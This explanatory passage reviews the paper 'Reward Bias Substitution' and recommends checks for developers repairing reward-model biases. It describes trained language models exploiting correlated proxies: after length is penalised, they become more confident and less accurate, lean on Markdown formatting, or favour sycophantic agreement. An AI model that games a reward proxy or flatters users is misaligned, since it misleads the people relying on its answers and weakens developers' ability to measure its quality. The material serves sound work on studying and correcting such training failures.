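A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make the model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* examines cases where suppressing one feature leads training to exploit a correlated one.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model's score is aL + bC, where L is length and C is confidence, both measured in standard deviations. Their correlation in the starting model's responses is ρ. If both are normally distributed and β is the weight of the KL penalty, full training raises average confidence by:

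(b + ρa) / β

Removing length from the reward sets a to zero, so the increase in average confidence becomes b/β. The correction therefore changes average confidence by −ρa/β, even though the reward for confidence stays the same. Hedges add words, so ρ is probably negative. In that case, the reward for length was lowering average confidence, and removing it raises average confidence. With a = 0.3, ρ = −0.4 and β = 0.2, the rise is 0.6 standard deviations.

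Quality can fall for the same reason. If quality correlates at 0.5 with length, the same correction lowers average quality by 0.75 standard deviations compared with leaving length in the reward.

In the paper's main experiment, described earlier, a length penalty made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct more confident but less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

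The researchers ran training four times at each of three penalty settings, including no penalty. Confidence and accuracy changed only with the penalty, which is good evidence that it caused both changes. It is less clear that the two have the same mechanism. Shorter responses may have left the model less room to work out an answer.

Ferrara and colleagues found a similar shift in formatting. When they used R-DPO at its published strength, average length fell sharply to 138 tokens, and the length-adjusted share of responses with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 58% in the starting model and 62% after ordinary DPO.

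*Reward Bias Substitution* also retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length on reward scores and subtracts it. With responses to all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the corrected scores of four models favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval, and those of all five favoured longer ones on school maths problems. The correlations within each prompt are the ones that matter in training, which compares responses to the same prompt. For one model, the correction made picking the highest-scoring response to the maths problems 3.6 points less accurate.

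### Checks after a repair

A developer can begin by extracting principles again from choices that reflect the repair. If they changed the labels, they can use the new ones. If they changed a reward model, they need its choices on fresh pairs, because the old labels would produce the old list. Repeating the extraction with different samples and models is worthwhile, since a length rule can disappear from a single run by chance. The rule may also return as one about "detail" or "thoroughness".

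The next check uses pairs in which the shorter response is better, such as a short complete response against a long padded one. The developer should select these pairs by judging the responses, without looking at which one won. Zhao and colleagues instead divided their test pairs by whether annotators had chosen the longer response. Their correction lowered one reward model's accuracy from 81% to 69% where the longer response had won, and raised it from 48% to 66% where the shorter one had. The narrower gap shows that the model relied less on length. But the developer shouldn't aim for equal accuracy in the two groups, since even a perfect judge of completeness scored 90% and 37% in the worked example.

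For a confidence rule, the equivalent pairs match a firm wrong answer with a correct answer that hedges for good reason. The developer should also pair firm correct answers with needlessly hedged versions of them, or a model could pass by always preferring hedges.

Features that the repair did not target also need measuring before and after it. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour sycophantic responses. The R-DPO result is a reason to track formatting too.

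These measurements should come from responses written after training on the repaired reward. The paper proves that tests on a fixed set of responses can give identical results for a successful repair, one that shifts the problem to another feature, and one that removes too much. The outcome also depends on the model being trained, so the paper recommends trying at least two starting models. A short training run is enough, or the developer can generate several responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. None of the 30 published repairs it surveyed came with all the evidence needed to confirm success.

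If quality falls, the developer can try removing only part of the length term, such as a quarter, half or three quarters. If one of these settings improves the responses, the full correction was too strong. If they all make the responses worse, length was probably a proxy for some aspect of quality that the rest of the reward model did not capture, and the developer should restore the length term until they can measure that aspect directly.
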